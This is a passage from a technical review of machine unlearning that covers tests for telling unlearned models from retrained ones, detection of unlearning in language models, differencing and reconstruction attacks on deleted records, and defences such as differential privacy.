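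Brimhall and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 and ran 128 trials for each setting, with a new random forget set each time. The adversary was right more than 60% of the time at every forget set size, and did better with larger sets. When the forget set was a whole class of 5,000 images, he was right every time with either test. That case is easy because a network trained without any pictures of cats hasn't learned to label anything "cat".

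A success rate of 60% means about 77 right answers out of 128. Guessing would do at least that well a little over 1% of the time, so luck does not plausibly explain a rate above 60% at every size. But the rates near 60% may be slightly too high. The adversary has to know whether the unlearned model should have the higher or the lower score, and the direction varied with the method and the size of the forget set. If Brimhall and colleagues chose the direction using the same 128 trials, even a useless test would appear to be right about 53.5% of the time on average.

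Seeing both models side by side also helps the adversary. He only has to decide which score is lower, whereas someone with a single model has to know what score to expect. If the scores of both kinds of model follow bell curves with the same spread, an adversary who is right 60% of the time with both models would be right about 57% of the time with only one, and an accuracy of 98% would fall to about 93%. In practice, a company normally releases only one model, and nobody outside sees the other.

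### The result against certified unlearning

KLDScore was right in every trial against Zhang and colleagues' certified method when 1,000 random images had to be forgotten, at each of five noise levels from σ = 0.00001 to σ = 0.1. Brimhall and colleagues conclude that a bound on the difference between two models does not make them indistinguishable. The mathematics in the previous section supports this conclusion, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than a score of 100% suggests.

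The unlearned model's score rose with σ, because noise moves a model away from the original. The retrained model had no added noise, so its score did not depend on σ. The two scores crossed somewhere between σ = 0.001 and σ = 0.01. Below the crossing, the adversary should pick the model closer to the original, and above it the one further away.

Above the crossing, the adversary is therefore mostly detecting the noise. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so at σ = 0.1 the noise vector has a length of about 330. The weight vectors in Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment had a length of at most 20. A network with that much noise added is easy to recognise, whatever it was trained on. But the certificate compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that has received the same noise, and Brimhall and colleagues used a retrained model without any. They quote the 2019 definition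 of certified removal, in which the reference model is trained without added noise, although Zhang and colleagues had changed that part of the definition.

This objection matters little at the lowest noise levels. With σ = 0.00001, the noise has a length of about 0.03, and adding it to the retrained model would hardly have changed that model's score. The result at σ = 0.001 is probably sound for the same reason, and it matters more because Zhang and colleagues used this value in their own CIFAR-10 experiment. A model unlearned with that noise level appears as easy to recognise as one unlearned by a heuristic method.

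Even so, the adversary's success was consistent with the certificate. A small ε requires noise that is large compared with Δ, the bound on the error. If we take Δ = 40, which follows from the cap of 20 on the length of the weights, the largest noise in the experiment gives an ε of about 82,000 for δ = 1/100,000. With an ε that large, the adversary can be right every time without violating the certificate. The value of δ limits the advantage only when ε is close to zero, so it gives no reason to expect a small advantage here, although Brimhall and colleagues write that the advantage was far higher than one would expect from δ.

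The theorem depends on that cap, so it may not apply to the models Brimhall and colleagues tested. They describe training with ordinary gradient descent and a penalty on large weights, and they don't mention a cap. Without one, there is no Δ from which to calculate a certificate.

They also infer that the method can never satisfy their definition, because they count it as not randomised. This overlooks the fresh noise the method adds at deletion, even though they vary the size of that noise, σ, in their experiment.

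The paper's explanation is that the certificate confines the unlearned model to a region around the retrained one but doesn't determine where in that region it will be. An adversary with the original model can then look for the candidate on the side nearest the original. This fairly describes a loose certificate. If ε were small and the bound held for every possible original, the noise would be much larger than the region, and the adversary would have no such side to look for.

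A fairer experiment would set σ from the error bound and add the same noise to the retrained model. Current bounds are so loose that the noise would probably make both networks useless and leave the adversary doing little better than chance.

### Language models

The evidence on large language models comes from a different comparison, between unlearned models and their originals. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell the two apart. They had no retrained models, presumably because retraining a model with billions of parameters costs too much.

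One study made four chat models with 7 to 34 billion parameters unlearn hazardous knowledge about biology and hacking, using WMDP, a set of 3,668 questions. One unlearning method, RMU, makes the model's internal activations on the hazardous text point in a fixed random direction. The other, NPO, treats the hazardous text as examples of bad answers and pushes the model's probabilities away from their starting values.

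Chen and colleagues trained two kinds of classifier. One used only the text that a model wrote. The other used the model's *pre-logit activations*, the internal numbers from which the model computes the probabilities of the next token. People who download a model can record these numbers, but a chatbot's users normally can't. Both kinds were trained on answers to WMDP questions and to general exam questions from MMLU, then tested on new questions from both collections and on ordinary chat prompts from a third, UltraChat.

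After NPO, the text alone was enough for high accuracy on every model, even when the prompt was unrelated to the deleted material. For Zephyr, the smallest of the four models, accuracy was 99 to 100%. The high accuracy is not very surprising, because NPO had damaged the models' writing in general.

RMU left fainter traces. The table gives the share of single answers that the text classifier attributed correctly, for the three larger models.

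| Model | Hazardous questions | General exam questions | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 93% | 79% | 68% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 95% | 77% | 65% |
| Yi, 34 billion | 94% | 96% | 87% |

For Zephyr, accuracy was 91% on hazardous questions and 54%, close to chance, on exam questions. With the activations, accuracy was above 98% for each of the four models when training and test answers came from the same model.

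These percentages are for a single answer, but an adversary can ask for more. If the classifier's mistakes are independent and equally common for both models, a majority vote over 100 answers raises accuracy from 65% to 99.9%. Even 54% rises to 99.4% with 1,000 answers. The figures for text are not an upper limit either. A slightly different classifier did 1 to 2 percentage points better on all three kinds of prompt for Llama, although Chen and colleagues report no improvement from more complex classifiers.

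Chen and colleagues also used a small language model, GPT-2, to measure how predictable the answers were, but this cruder measure missed much of the difference. On exam questions, the distributions of predictability scores for Yi and its unlearned version were indistinguishable, yet the text classifier attributed 96% of the answers correctly. The traces were easier to find inside the networks. RMU edits a few of the middle layers, and the activations there had shifted along their main direction of variation, most clearly in Yi. By the last layer, the shift no longer showed up along any single direction the researchers examined, but a small neural network could still learn to recognise it.

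High accuracy is less impressive when the classifier was trained on answers from the same two models it has to tell apart. Almost any two models differ in some way, and a classifier with enough examples will learn the difference. A better test is to train the classifier on one pair of models and try it on another, because it can then succeed only by detecting an effect that unlearning has on models in general.

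Classifiers trained on one model had mixed results on others. One trained on Zephyr's activations was right 99% of the time on Qwen and Yi, but 75% on Llama. One trained on Llama scored between 49% and 58% on the other three, which is little or no better than guessing. Chen and colleagues say the other classifiers transfer with an accuracy of at least 82%, but their table has two values of about 75%. All the models in this test had unlearned the same material with the same method, so the test doesn't show that a classifier would detect a method it wasn't trained on.

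The experiments included no retrained model, which is a serious gap if we want to know whether an unlearned model resembles a retrained one. A model retrained without any hazardous text would also answer WMDP questions differently from the original, and we can't tell from these experiments whether the classifier would call it "unlearned" or "original". The experiments do show that someone with many answers from known models can recognise an edited version. Chen and colleagues worry that an attacker could use this to find the unlearned models among many public ones, and then concentrate on restoring what those models had lost.

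### Detection without any leftover data

An adversary can succeed even when unlearning had nothing to remove, so success alone doesn't show that information about the forget set remains. In the one-weight example in the previous section, the original model contained no information about the forget set, yet the adversary was right about 92% of the time by recognising only the original's random starting point.

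KLDScore could be detecting a similar family resemblance. One could test this by running the unlearning method on images the original model had never been trained on and comparing the result with a separately trained model. If the adversary could tell these two models apart just as well, he would be detecting only that the developer had edited an existing model. Brimhall and colleagues did not run this control.

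Ribero and colleagues show that even genuine retraining can fail a test for indistinguishability. They trained an image network on CIFAR-10 and applied simplified versions of several unlearning methods to make it forget ten random images. They also retrained the network without those images in two unusual ways, once with half as many training steps and once with a different batch size (the number of images per update). They then tested whether each resulting model had the same distribution as a standard retrained model.

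Three of their four tests for exact equality rejected every model every time, including the two retrained ones. The fourth, based on an estimate of the KL divergence, rejected the network with half the training steps 50% of the time, the fine-tuned one 20% of the time, and the others never. Ribero and colleagues suspect that their estimate works badly on ten-dimensional outputs, or that the ratio of the probabilities was hard to estimate. Either way, a low estimate of the KL divergence did not show that the models were the same.

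They also tried a more lenient test, based on the *hockey-stick divergence*. For two distributions P and Q, this is the largest value of P(S) − e^ε Q(S) over all events S. If it is at most δ in both directions, the distributions are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable. Their test used ε = 0.1 and looked for any value above zero. It always rejected the network retrained with half the steps, and it rejected the one with a different batch size 40% of the time. It rejected two of the approximate methods 10% of the time and never rejected a third. By this standard, some edited models resembled standard retraining more closely than these retrained networks did.

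Two of the models that the tests rejected had never been trained on the ten images, so a rejection doesn't tell an outsider whether a model contains deleted data. One could still defend the definition of unlearning by arguing that retraining is a fair reference only if the developer keeps the procedure the same. A different batch size makes it a different training algorithm, and the definition doesn't require two algorithms to agree.

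### Closer to the original or to the retrained model?

Ribero and colleagues propose comparing three models instead of two. Their *three-sample test* asks whether the unlearned model is closer to the original than to the retrained one. As a distance, they use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the averages of many smooth functions over two sets of samples. The test starts from the assumption that

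MMD(unlearned, retrained) ≤ MMD(unlearned, original)

and rejects it only if the data provide strong evidence to the contrary. A rejection counts as evidence that the unlearning was ineffective. The table shows how often each kind of test rejected each model.

| Model | Exact equality (MMD) | Hockey-stick, ε = 0.1 | Three-sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retained set | 100% | 100% | 100% |
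| Pruning (removing weights) | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Random labels | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Retrained, half the steps | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Retrained, different batch size | 100% | 40% | 0% |

The three-sample test correctly cleared both retrained networks. Of the approximate methods, only training on random labels passed. Ribero and colleagues caution that they implemented simplified versions of the methods and that the results are not a ranking.

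A model can pass this test without being close to a retrained one. If the models are points on a line, with the original at 0 and the retrained model at 1, an unlearned model at 0.6 passes, although it has covered only 60% of the distance. A model at 100 also passes, because it is 99 away from the retrained model and 100 away from the original. Unlearning that damages a network can therefore look effective if the damage moves it in the direction of the retrained model. Golatkar and colleagues found that training on random labels made a network's confidence on the forgotten images unlike that of a retrained network, so passing the test is not enough to show that this method comes close to retraining.

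The test also favors the developer when evidence is weak. With too few samples, it rarely produces strong evidence, so nearly every method passes. To put the burden of proof on the developer, an auditor would have to assume instead that the unlearned model is closer to the original, and require evidence against that assumption.

A rejection does not prove that deleted data still affects the model either. A method might remove every trace of ten images and leave the rest of the original network as it was. If the original training procedure had a larger effect than ten images out of 50,000, the result could still be closer to the original. Ribero and colleagues therefore describe a rejection as a proxy for evidence that unlearning failed. They also suggest testing whether the unlearned model could have come from *any* procedure for training on the retained set. This would be closer to what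 the person whose data was deleted wants to know, but they say that building a practical version is an open problem.

### When the order of training matters

Language models are usually trained in stages, for example on general text, then on instructions, then on examples of safe behaviour. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He et al., 2025) shows that the order of these stages can affect what unlearning does. The paper studies *local* methods, which use only the gradients of the loss on the forget set, without using the retained data or the model's history.

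Their theorem is about linear models with more weights than training examples. Two such models train on the same two datasets in opposite orders and end up with slightly different weights. Both then unlearn the same forget set by gradient ascent. If Δ₀ is the difference between their weights at the start, the difference after t steps is

Δ_t = (I + M)^t Δ₀, with M = (2η/k) XᵀX

where I is the identity matrix, X contains the inputs of the k forget-set examples and η sets the step size. In the directions that these inputs span, M stretches the difference at every step.

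With a single weight w, one forget-set example with the target y, and M = 0.1, each step replaces w by w + 0.1(w − y). If two models start at 1.00 and 1.01, the gap between them grows by 10% per step, because the target cancels out when we subtract one update from the other. After 50 steps the gap is about 1.17. Two models this far apart can't both be close to the same retrained model, so a local method that ignores the training history must fail for at least one of them.

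This argument assumes that both models should match the same retrained model. If retraining follows the same stages in the same order, though, each training history has its own target, and the distance between the two unlearned models doesn't by itself show that either has missed its target. Gradient ascent on a squared error will eventually overshoot any fixed target, because the error grows without limit. But after a few steps, a local method could in principle come close to both targets.

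Yu and colleagues found the same dependence on order in language models. They fine-tuned five models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on instructions, facts about invented authors, mathematics and polite refusals of unsafe requests. They varied whether the refusals came first, second, third or last, then made each model unlearn them. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and unlearning method, unlearning was slowest when the refusals had come last. With gradient ascent on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average log probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 when the refusals had come first and by 2.9 when they had come last. For two of the larger models, the effect on a mathematics test differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders.

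The order of training also affected how thoroughly a model forgot. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a Llama model two differently worded unsafe answers and a refusal for each of 40 prompts, in six different orders. They then made each resulting model unlearn one of the two unsafe wordings. The other wording also became unlikely in two of the six models, but it survived in the other four. So the same algorithm, applied to the same data, removed the content from some models but only one phrasing of it from others.

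None of these experiments included a retrained model, so they don't measure how far the unlearned models were from one. But they show that an auditor could reject a model because its stages came in a different order from the reference model's, just as Ribero and colleagues' tests rejected one because of its batch size.

Yu and colleagues prove that unlearned models with different histories drift apart, which could happen even if neither model contained any information about the forget set. Their theorem covers gradient ascent on linear models, and they explicitly exclude certified methods, methods that use retained data and methods that prepare for deletion during training. Ribero (2026), in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, draws two much broader conclusions from this work, neither of which it proves: that a model can never perfectly forget data through changes to its current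 settings, and that it will always keep a footprint of the data unless it retraces its original training.

### The same weights from different data

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi and colleagues, 2022), cited by Brimhall and colleagues, casts doubt on whether an adversary can prove that the forget set was in the training data by examining the weights. The paper describes an attack called *forging*, in which a developer who trained on the forget set produces a false record of training without it by choosing and ordering batches of retained data so that they lead to the same weights.

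A model with a single number w, trained on the data 1, 2, 3 and 10, shows how this can work. Suppose the developer has to delete the 2. A training step on a batch moves w towards the average of the batch, so a step on the 2 alone has the same effect as a step on the 1 and the 3 together. In the training record, the developer can replace every step that used the 2 with one that used the 1 and the 3, and this false record leads to exactly the w he already has. For a real network with millions of weights, an exact match would be much harder to find.

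If two datasets can lead to the same weights, the weights alone can't prove which one the developer used, but they can still be strong evidence. An honest developer who retrains picks batches at random, and is very unlikely to pick the ones that reproduce an existing model. So if a supposedly retrained model matches the original, an adversary has good reason to suspect that the developer never retrained it, even if a training record without the forget set leads to the same weights.

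## What can comparing the two versions reveal about the deleted data?

An adversary who holds both versions of a model may want the deleted record itself, however the developer made the second version. Comparing the two can help him recover it even if the developer fully retrained the model.

Suppose a company publishes a mean salary of 50,000 for its 1,000 employees. One employee asks the company to delete her record, and it publishes a new mean of 49,970 for the other 999. The salaries added up to 50,000,000 before the deletion and 999 × 49,970 = 49,920,030 afterwards, so her salary was 79,970.

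The deletion was perfect by the usual standard, because the new mean is exactly what the company would have published if it had never known her salary. The KL divergence from retraining is therefore zero, and an (ε, δ) certificate holds with ε = δ = 0. But the certificate covers only the new mean, and the adversary also has the old one. He could learn almost nothing about her from the old mean alone.

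If the company rounds both means to whole numbers, he can still work out her salary to within about 1,000. If it rounds them to the nearest hundred, both are 50,000 and he learns very little. Deleting several records together also helps protect individual salaries. If ten employees leave in one batch, he learns only the sum of their salaries, unless he already knows nine of the salaries.

This is a *differencing attack*. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) describes such attacks as well known and mentions the argument that people who ask for deletion may knowingly accept this risk. Chourasia and Shah (2023), in *Forget Unlearning*, leave these attacks out of their analysis because, in their view, the right to be forgotten does not cover an attack that relies on information published before the request.

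### From the change in weights to the deleted record

In linear regression, the change in the weights gives away the deleted record in much the same way. Let x be the record's inputs and y its target, and let w_o and w_c be the original and retrained weights. Training minimises the sum of ½(y − xᵀw)² over the data. At w_o the gradient of this sum is zero, so the deleted record's gradient and that of the retained records cancel. The deleted record's gradient is −x(y − xᵀw_o). The retained records' loss is quadratic with its minimum at w_c, so its gradient at w_o is H(w_o − w_c), where H is the sum of xxᵀ over the retained records. Therefore

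H(w_o − w_c) = x (y − xᵀw_o).

The right side is the deleted input x multiplied by a single number, the original model's error on that record. If the model has an intercept, one entry of x is always 1, so the same entry of the right side equals the error. The adversary can then use the error to work out the rest of the record.

For example, suppose four employees have 0, 1, 2 and 3 years of experience and earn 1, 2, 3 and 8, in tens of thousands. The best-fitting line for all four is 0.2 + 2.2 × years. After the fourth employee's data is deleted, it is 1 + 1 × years. The original weights minus the new ones, w_o − w_c, are (−0.8, 1.2). For the three remaining employees, H has the rows (3, 3) and (3, 5), so H(w_o − w_c) is (1.2, 3.6). The original model's error on the deleted employee was therefore 1.2, and that employee had 3.6/1.2 = 3 years of experience. The original line predicts 6.8 for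 3 years, so the employee's salary was 6.8 + 1.2 = 8, or 80,000.

An adversary without the retained data doesn't know H exactly, but he may be able to estimate it from similar data because H depends only on general statistics of the inputs. In *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024) report a near-perfect attack on linear regression and extend it to other loss functions and architectures, with experiments on tabular and image data. They point out that models as simple as linear regression might not have raised any privacy concern without the deletion.

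For a neural network, the relation holds approximately if the second version ends up near the first. Retraining with a new random seed usually ends far away, and most of the difference in weights then comes from the seeds. An approximate method that edits the original weights can leave a difference with much less of this noise. For example, one step of gradient ascent moves the weights exactly along the gradient of the forget set's loss. In a fully connected first layer, a single record's gradient for a neuron's weights is the input times some number, and its gradient for the neuron's bias is that number, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the input.

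Certified unlearning does not necessarily prevent a comparison of the two versions from revealing the deleted data. *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) computes a vector for each training record that approximates how the final weights would have differed if training had skipped that record. To delete the record, the developer adds its vector to the weights, along with the noise the certificate requires. Anyone who has the weights from before and after the deletion can subtract one from the other to recover the vector plus the noise. The noise only has to mask the approximation's error relative to real retraining, so a more accurate approximation needs less noise and makes the vector easier to recover.

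### Guessing which record the developer deleted

Many adversaries can't read the weights but can query both versions. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) introduced an attack for them. To find out whether the developer deleted a particular record, the adversary sends it to both versions and compares the probabilities they return.

To learn what a deletion looks like, the adversary trains *shadow models*, which imitate the target, on his own data. He retrains each one many times, leaving out a different record each time. He then trains a classifier on pairs of outputs, using the deleted records as positive examples and records that no shadow model has seen as negative ones. The researchers tried giving the classifier the two sets of probabilities side by side, and also tried giving it the difference between them. The difference worked better against models that had not overfitted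 their training data.

The AUC measures the attack's success. It is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen deleted record a higher score than a randomly chosen record the model never saw. Random guessing gives 0.5. The table compares the attack with ordinary membership inference, which uses only the original model. In every case, the training set had 5,000 records, and the developer deleted one by retraining the model from scratch without it.

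| Model and data | AUC with both versions | AUC with the original only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Instagram check-ins in New York | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Decision tree, census incomes | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Small image network, MNIST | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Small neural network, census incomes | 0.51 | 0.50 |

In the first two rows, the original model protected its training records well, and the deletion exposed one of them. The last two rows show that this doesn't always happen. An AUC is also an average over records, so it doesn't measure how many deletions an adversary could identify with confidence.

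The adversary didn't need to imitate the target closely. The attack worked almost as well, with an AUC of 0.93, when the shadow models were trained on check-ins in New York and the target decision tree on check-ins in Los Angeles. Deleting other records at the same time weakened the attack. For logistic regression, the AUC fell from 0.97 when one record was deleted to 0.84 when ten were deleted together.

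To run the attack, the adversary needs the original model's answer for the record, which he can save before the deletion. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) mentions that he can instead clone the original model while it is still available and query the clone later.

Other attacks do not need a candidate record. *Machine Unlearning: A Comprehensive Survey* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes one by Gao and others that reconstructs a deleted record, or just its label, from the outputs of both versions. Such reconstructions can be rough. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* notes that in a related attack on models updated with new images, the recovered images did not look very much like the real ones.

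Comparing two versions could also help an adversary extract deleted text from a language model. Suppose the original model was trained on a customer's phone number, and the adversary knows the words before it. For one of the digits, the original gives 0 a probability of 0.40 and 7 a probability of 0.30, while the model retrained without the number gives them 0.42 and 0.06. With only the original, he would guess 0, which is common in numbers of this kind. But the deletion barely changed the probability of 0 and cut that of 7 to a fifth, so 7 is probably the right digit. He can repeat this for each digit that follows.

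### Records that remain in the training set

A deletion can also expose people who did not ask for one. Cohen and colleagues give the median as a simple example. Suppose five people earn 30,000, 35,000, 40,000, 60,000 and 90,000, and a company publishes the median, 40,000. When the highest earner leaves, the two middle values are 35,000 and 40,000. If the company publishes the lower one, it reveals the exact salary of someone who is still in the data.

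For machine-learning models, the 2020 attack did poorly against retained records, with an AUC below 0.6 in every test. More recent attacks have done much better, at least on image networks. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies a user who asks the developer to delete 5% of the training images and then wants to know which other images the developer used. He can query both versions for probabilities, and he knows the architecture, the training and unlearning procedures, and the type of data.

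For each image, the adversary subtracts the original model's probability for the right label from the new model's. If the models have memorised a retained image, both give its right label a high probability, so the difference is near zero. For an image that neither model was trained on, the two probabilities are more likely to differ. The adversary uses shadow models to estimate the typical spread of these differences for retained and for unseen images. He then transforms the differences, fits a bell curve to each group, and chooses the curve that makes the observed difference more likely.

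With full retraining, this attack was right for 91 to 94% of images on CIFAR-10, depending on the network, and for 82% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. With only one version, the same method was right for 82 to 86% on CIFAR-10 and 69 to 70% on SVHN. Comparing the two versions therefore added 8 to 9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and about 12 on SVHN. Most of the leak on CIFAR-10 came from the networks' memorisation of their training data, which either version reveals.

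Even that addition may not come entirely from the deletion. Two networks trained on the same data with different seeds would also agree on images that both have memorised and disagree more often on images that neither has seen. The retrained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 scored only 67% on validation images, compared with 81% for the original. Xue and colleagues attribute this to the network's complexity, but losing a twentieth of the data would not normally reduce accuracy so much, so the two training runs may have differed in other ways. A useful control would be to retrain on *all* the data with a new seed and run the same attack. If the attack worked as well, a user would benefit from retraining even if the company had deleted nothing.

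*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives the adversary a harder task. He has to sort records into deleted, retained and never used, so random guessing is right one time in three. He has data for training shadow models but doesn't know the target's architecture or the unlearning method. His classifier uses the probability each version assigns to the correct label, or the sum and difference of the two probabilities.

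When a ResNet-18 was retrained in full, the attack classified records from three image datasets with 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100, 59% on CINIC-10 and 92.5% on TinyImageNet. Its advantage came from looking at both versions' outputs together. On CIFAR-100, running ordinary membership inference on each version separately and then combining the results was only 57% accurate.

The attack correctly identified 95% of retained TinyImageNet records. An older membership-inference attack identified 72% of them using the original model and either 83% or 86% using the retrained one (two tables in the paper give different figures). These percentages leave out false alarms, so an attack that labelled every record "retained" would score 100%. The three-way results do count mistakes on the other records, and the attack usually did best on the retained ones there too.

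Approximate unlearning sometimes leaked less than retraining. Against a network unlearned by gradient ascent, the three-way attack was right for 75% of CIFAR-100 records and 83% of TinyImageNet records, both lower than against a fully retrained network. A method that barely changes the original model does badly in the previous section's test because the result is easy to tell from a retrained model. But it also gives this adversary fewer differences to examine, and if a developer ignores the deletion request altogether, comparing the two versions reveals nothing.

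### Releases that are harmless one at a time

Cohen and colleagues describe an artificial algorithm that shows that a guarantee on single releases can fail completely. The algorithm ignores its data and publishes a random string of bits, say 1011. When asked to delete the record 0110, it flips the bits of that string wherever the record has a 1 and publishes the result, 1101. Each string alone is uniformly random and contains no information about anyone, but comparing the two reveals the deleted record, because they differ exactly where the record has a 1.

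That attack needs a release from before the deletion. Chourasia and Shah find two ways an adversary can recover the deleted record even if he sees only what the company publishes afterwards.

In the first case, people's deletion requests depend on what the company has published. Suppose a company publishes the sum of three people's numbers. Two of the numbers are −2 and 2, and the third is either −1 or 1. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative number asks for deletion; otherwise, everyone with a positive number does. If the third number is −1, the sum is −1, the two negative numbers are deleted, and the new sum is 2. If the third number is 1, the new sum is −2. An adversary who knows how people react can work out the deleted third number from the new sum, without seeing the old sum or the requests.

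The company handled each request by recomputing the sum without the deleted numbers, which is perfect retraining. But the remaining data still depended on the deleted record. Chourasia and Shah also prove that this problem can occur under a definition of unlearning designed for such requests. In their construction, a single release after the tenth edit has at least a 99.2% probability of revealing the record that edit removed. In this worst case, the adversary designs the rule for how people react. More realistically, a published model reveals that one person was in its training data, and many members of his group then ask for deletion. The group's reduced presence in the next model is a clue that he belongs to it.

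The second way does not need such reactions. An unlearning algorithm may store partial computations to handle later deletions faster, and this hidden state can retain information about a record after its deletion. Suppose the deleted record is a single yes or no. The company secretly keeps a note of it and adds one extra bit to every model it publishes from then on. Each bit matches the note 54% of the time. A company that had never known the record would add a fair coin flip.

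The two probabilities for the bit, 54% and 46%, are 1.08 and 0.92 times a fair coin's 50%. Both ratios fall between 0.905 and 1.105, the limits for ε = 0.1, so each release satisfies the certificate. But an adversary who goes by the majority of the bits is right about 79% of the time after 100 releases and more than 99% of the time after 1,000. Chourasia and Shah prove that an algorithm with this weakness exists for every ε above zero.

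This is consistent with the earlier rule that budgets add up, because 1,000 releases at ε = 0.1 have a total ε of 100. The usual definition of unlearning limits the ε of each release but not the total. Chourasia and Shah conclude that algorithms with hidden state cannot be trusted, and they name some published ones that have it. Their theorem shows that an algorithm could leak a record in this way and keep its certificate, but it doesn't show that any of the published algorithms leaks records this way.

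### Rebuilding a dataset through deletions

The median reveals someone's exact salary even if nobody leaves, so the median example may not show that deletion itself causes the leak. Cohen and colleagues prove that there is a task that a company can perform privately as long as nobody deletes anything, but that exposes almost everyone once people do. An attacker who controls a small number of records can have them deleted one after another and reconstruct nearly the whole dataset from the successive results. This works against any algorithm that solves the task accurately, provided the company retrains perfectly after each deletion.

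The first attack is a simpler one, adapted from earlier work by Jain and others. Suppose people are numbered from 1 to n, and a clinic's dataset contains the number of every person with a certain illness. The clinic has to publish roughly how many numbers appear in its dataset 2, 5, 8 and so on times (any count that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3). Adding or removing one record changes the published total by at most 1, so a little noise, of size about 1/ε, is enough to hide any individual.

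Suppose the attacker has added 3n copies of every number. He chooses a group of people and has two copies of each of their numbers deleted. For a healthy person in the group, the remaining copies leave a remainder of 1. If the person is ill, the clinic's own record raises the remainder to 2. Numbers outside the group have a remainder of 0 or 1. The clinic's next answer is therefore the number of ill people in the group, plus noise. The attacker then has a third copy of each of the group's numbers deleted, which restores the original remainders, and chooses another group.

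After getting answers about roughly n well-chosen overlapping groups drawn from n people, the adversary can work out whether each person is ill, for almost all of them, unless the noise in each answer is at least on the order of √n. For a million people, √n is 1,000, far more than the noise needed to keep one answer private.

This attack needs 3n² planted records, more than the number of people it exposes. Cohen and colleagues need fewer planted records because they change the task. They fix the n questions in advance and divide them into batches. The number of "star" records in the dataset determines which batch the clinic has to answer. The attacker controls all the stars, and as he deletes them, the clinic moves from one batch to the next until it has answered every question.

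One batch is small enough to answer privately with noise well below √n. The batches' star counts are far enough apart that the clinic can choose the right batch from a noisy count, so the choice also reveals little. The number of stars has to grow with the size of the dataset, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly.

This slow growth depends on a weaker form of privacy than usual, in which δ only has to shrink towards zero as the dataset grows. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the weaker form still prevents an attacker from reconstructing even 1% of the records when nobody deletes anything. For other values of ε and δ, the attacker needs more than on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² records. With ε = 1 and a δ of one in a billion, that expression is about 21, though the true number also includes constants and a slowly growing factor.

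The task is artificial, and nobody has shown that ordinary model training exposes a whole dataset in this way. Cohen and colleagues say their result is not a reason to reject existing unlearning algorithms. They prove that matching a retrained model, even perfectly, does not guarantee privacy for the people who remain in the dataset and who, unlike those who leave, never chose to take the risk.

### Defences and their cost

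*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* tests four defences. Publishing only the largest probability instead of all of them made almost no difference. The attack's AUC against logistic regression on the New York check-ins fell from 0.98 to 0.95. Publishing only the predicted label reduced it to about 0.55, and to 0.50 for decision trees, because deleting one record seldom changes a label. But according to the paper, an adversary may be able to recover much of the hidden probabilities by sampling many labels, a stronger attack that it did not test. Temperature scaling, which rescales a network's outputs to make it less overconfident, reduced the AUC to between 0.61 and 0.65.

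The fourth defence was to train both versions with differential privacy, by adding noise to the gradients. This reduced the AUC to 0.52 or less, even with ε = 4.64. A guarantee at that ε allows an adversary an advantage of up to 0.98 from a single version, so the low AUC partly reflects the limits of this particular attack. At ε = 0.7, the AUC was 0.50 and the guarantee is more useful. It covers each version separately, so for an adversary who compares them, the two ε values add up to 1.4.

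Differential privacy also stopped Xue and colleagues' attack on retained images, which was then right only 49 to 54% of the time. But the networks' accuracy fell by 33 to 43%, which they concede may make the model unusable. Stopping the training early reduced accuracy less on SVHN. After 50 rounds instead of 200, the attack on one network was right 74% of the time instead of 82%, and the network's accuracy was 90.3% instead of 92.8%. On CIFAR-10, the attack was still right 81% of the time after only 10 rounds, although accuracy had dropped from 83% to 64%.

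*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* found that *dropout* gave the best balance between privacy and accuracy. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which discourages memorisation. Returning only labels and using differential privacy also weakened that attack.

A company can also process deletion requests in batches, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of any one deletion. However, it cannot wait long to do this, because data-protection law requires erasure without undue delay, which Chourasia and Shah say is typically a month.

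SISA retrains only the part of an ensemble that used the deleted record. The 2020 attack did worse against it than against full retraining, presumably because averaging over five models dilutes one record's influence. But the three-way attack of 2026 did slightly better against SISA than against full retraining on two of three image collections, and on TinyImageNet it sorted 96% of records correctly.

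## What would a guarantee against this adversary require?

The limits in the earlier sections, whether from a KL divergence or from ε and δ, hold for an adversary with unlimited computing power. Cryptographers usually want a guarantee only against *efficient* adversaries. Brimhall and colleagues propose this weaker standard for unlearning, with an adversary who has the original model.

### Computational indistinguishability

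A cryptographic scheme has a *security parameter* λ, such as the length of a secret key in bits, which its designer can increase to make the scheme safer. An adversary is *efficient* if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in λ. Two distributions are *computationally indistinguishable* if every efficient adversary's advantage in telling them apart is *negligible*, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1/λ^c for every constant c as λ grows.

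An advantage of 2^−λ is negligible, but an advantage of 1/λ² is not. An adversary who gains 1/λ² from each independent observation becomes nearly certain after about λ⁴ of them, or about 270 million when λ = 128. Collecting that many still counts as efficient because λ⁴ is polynomial in λ. A negligible advantage stays negligible after any polynomial number of observations.

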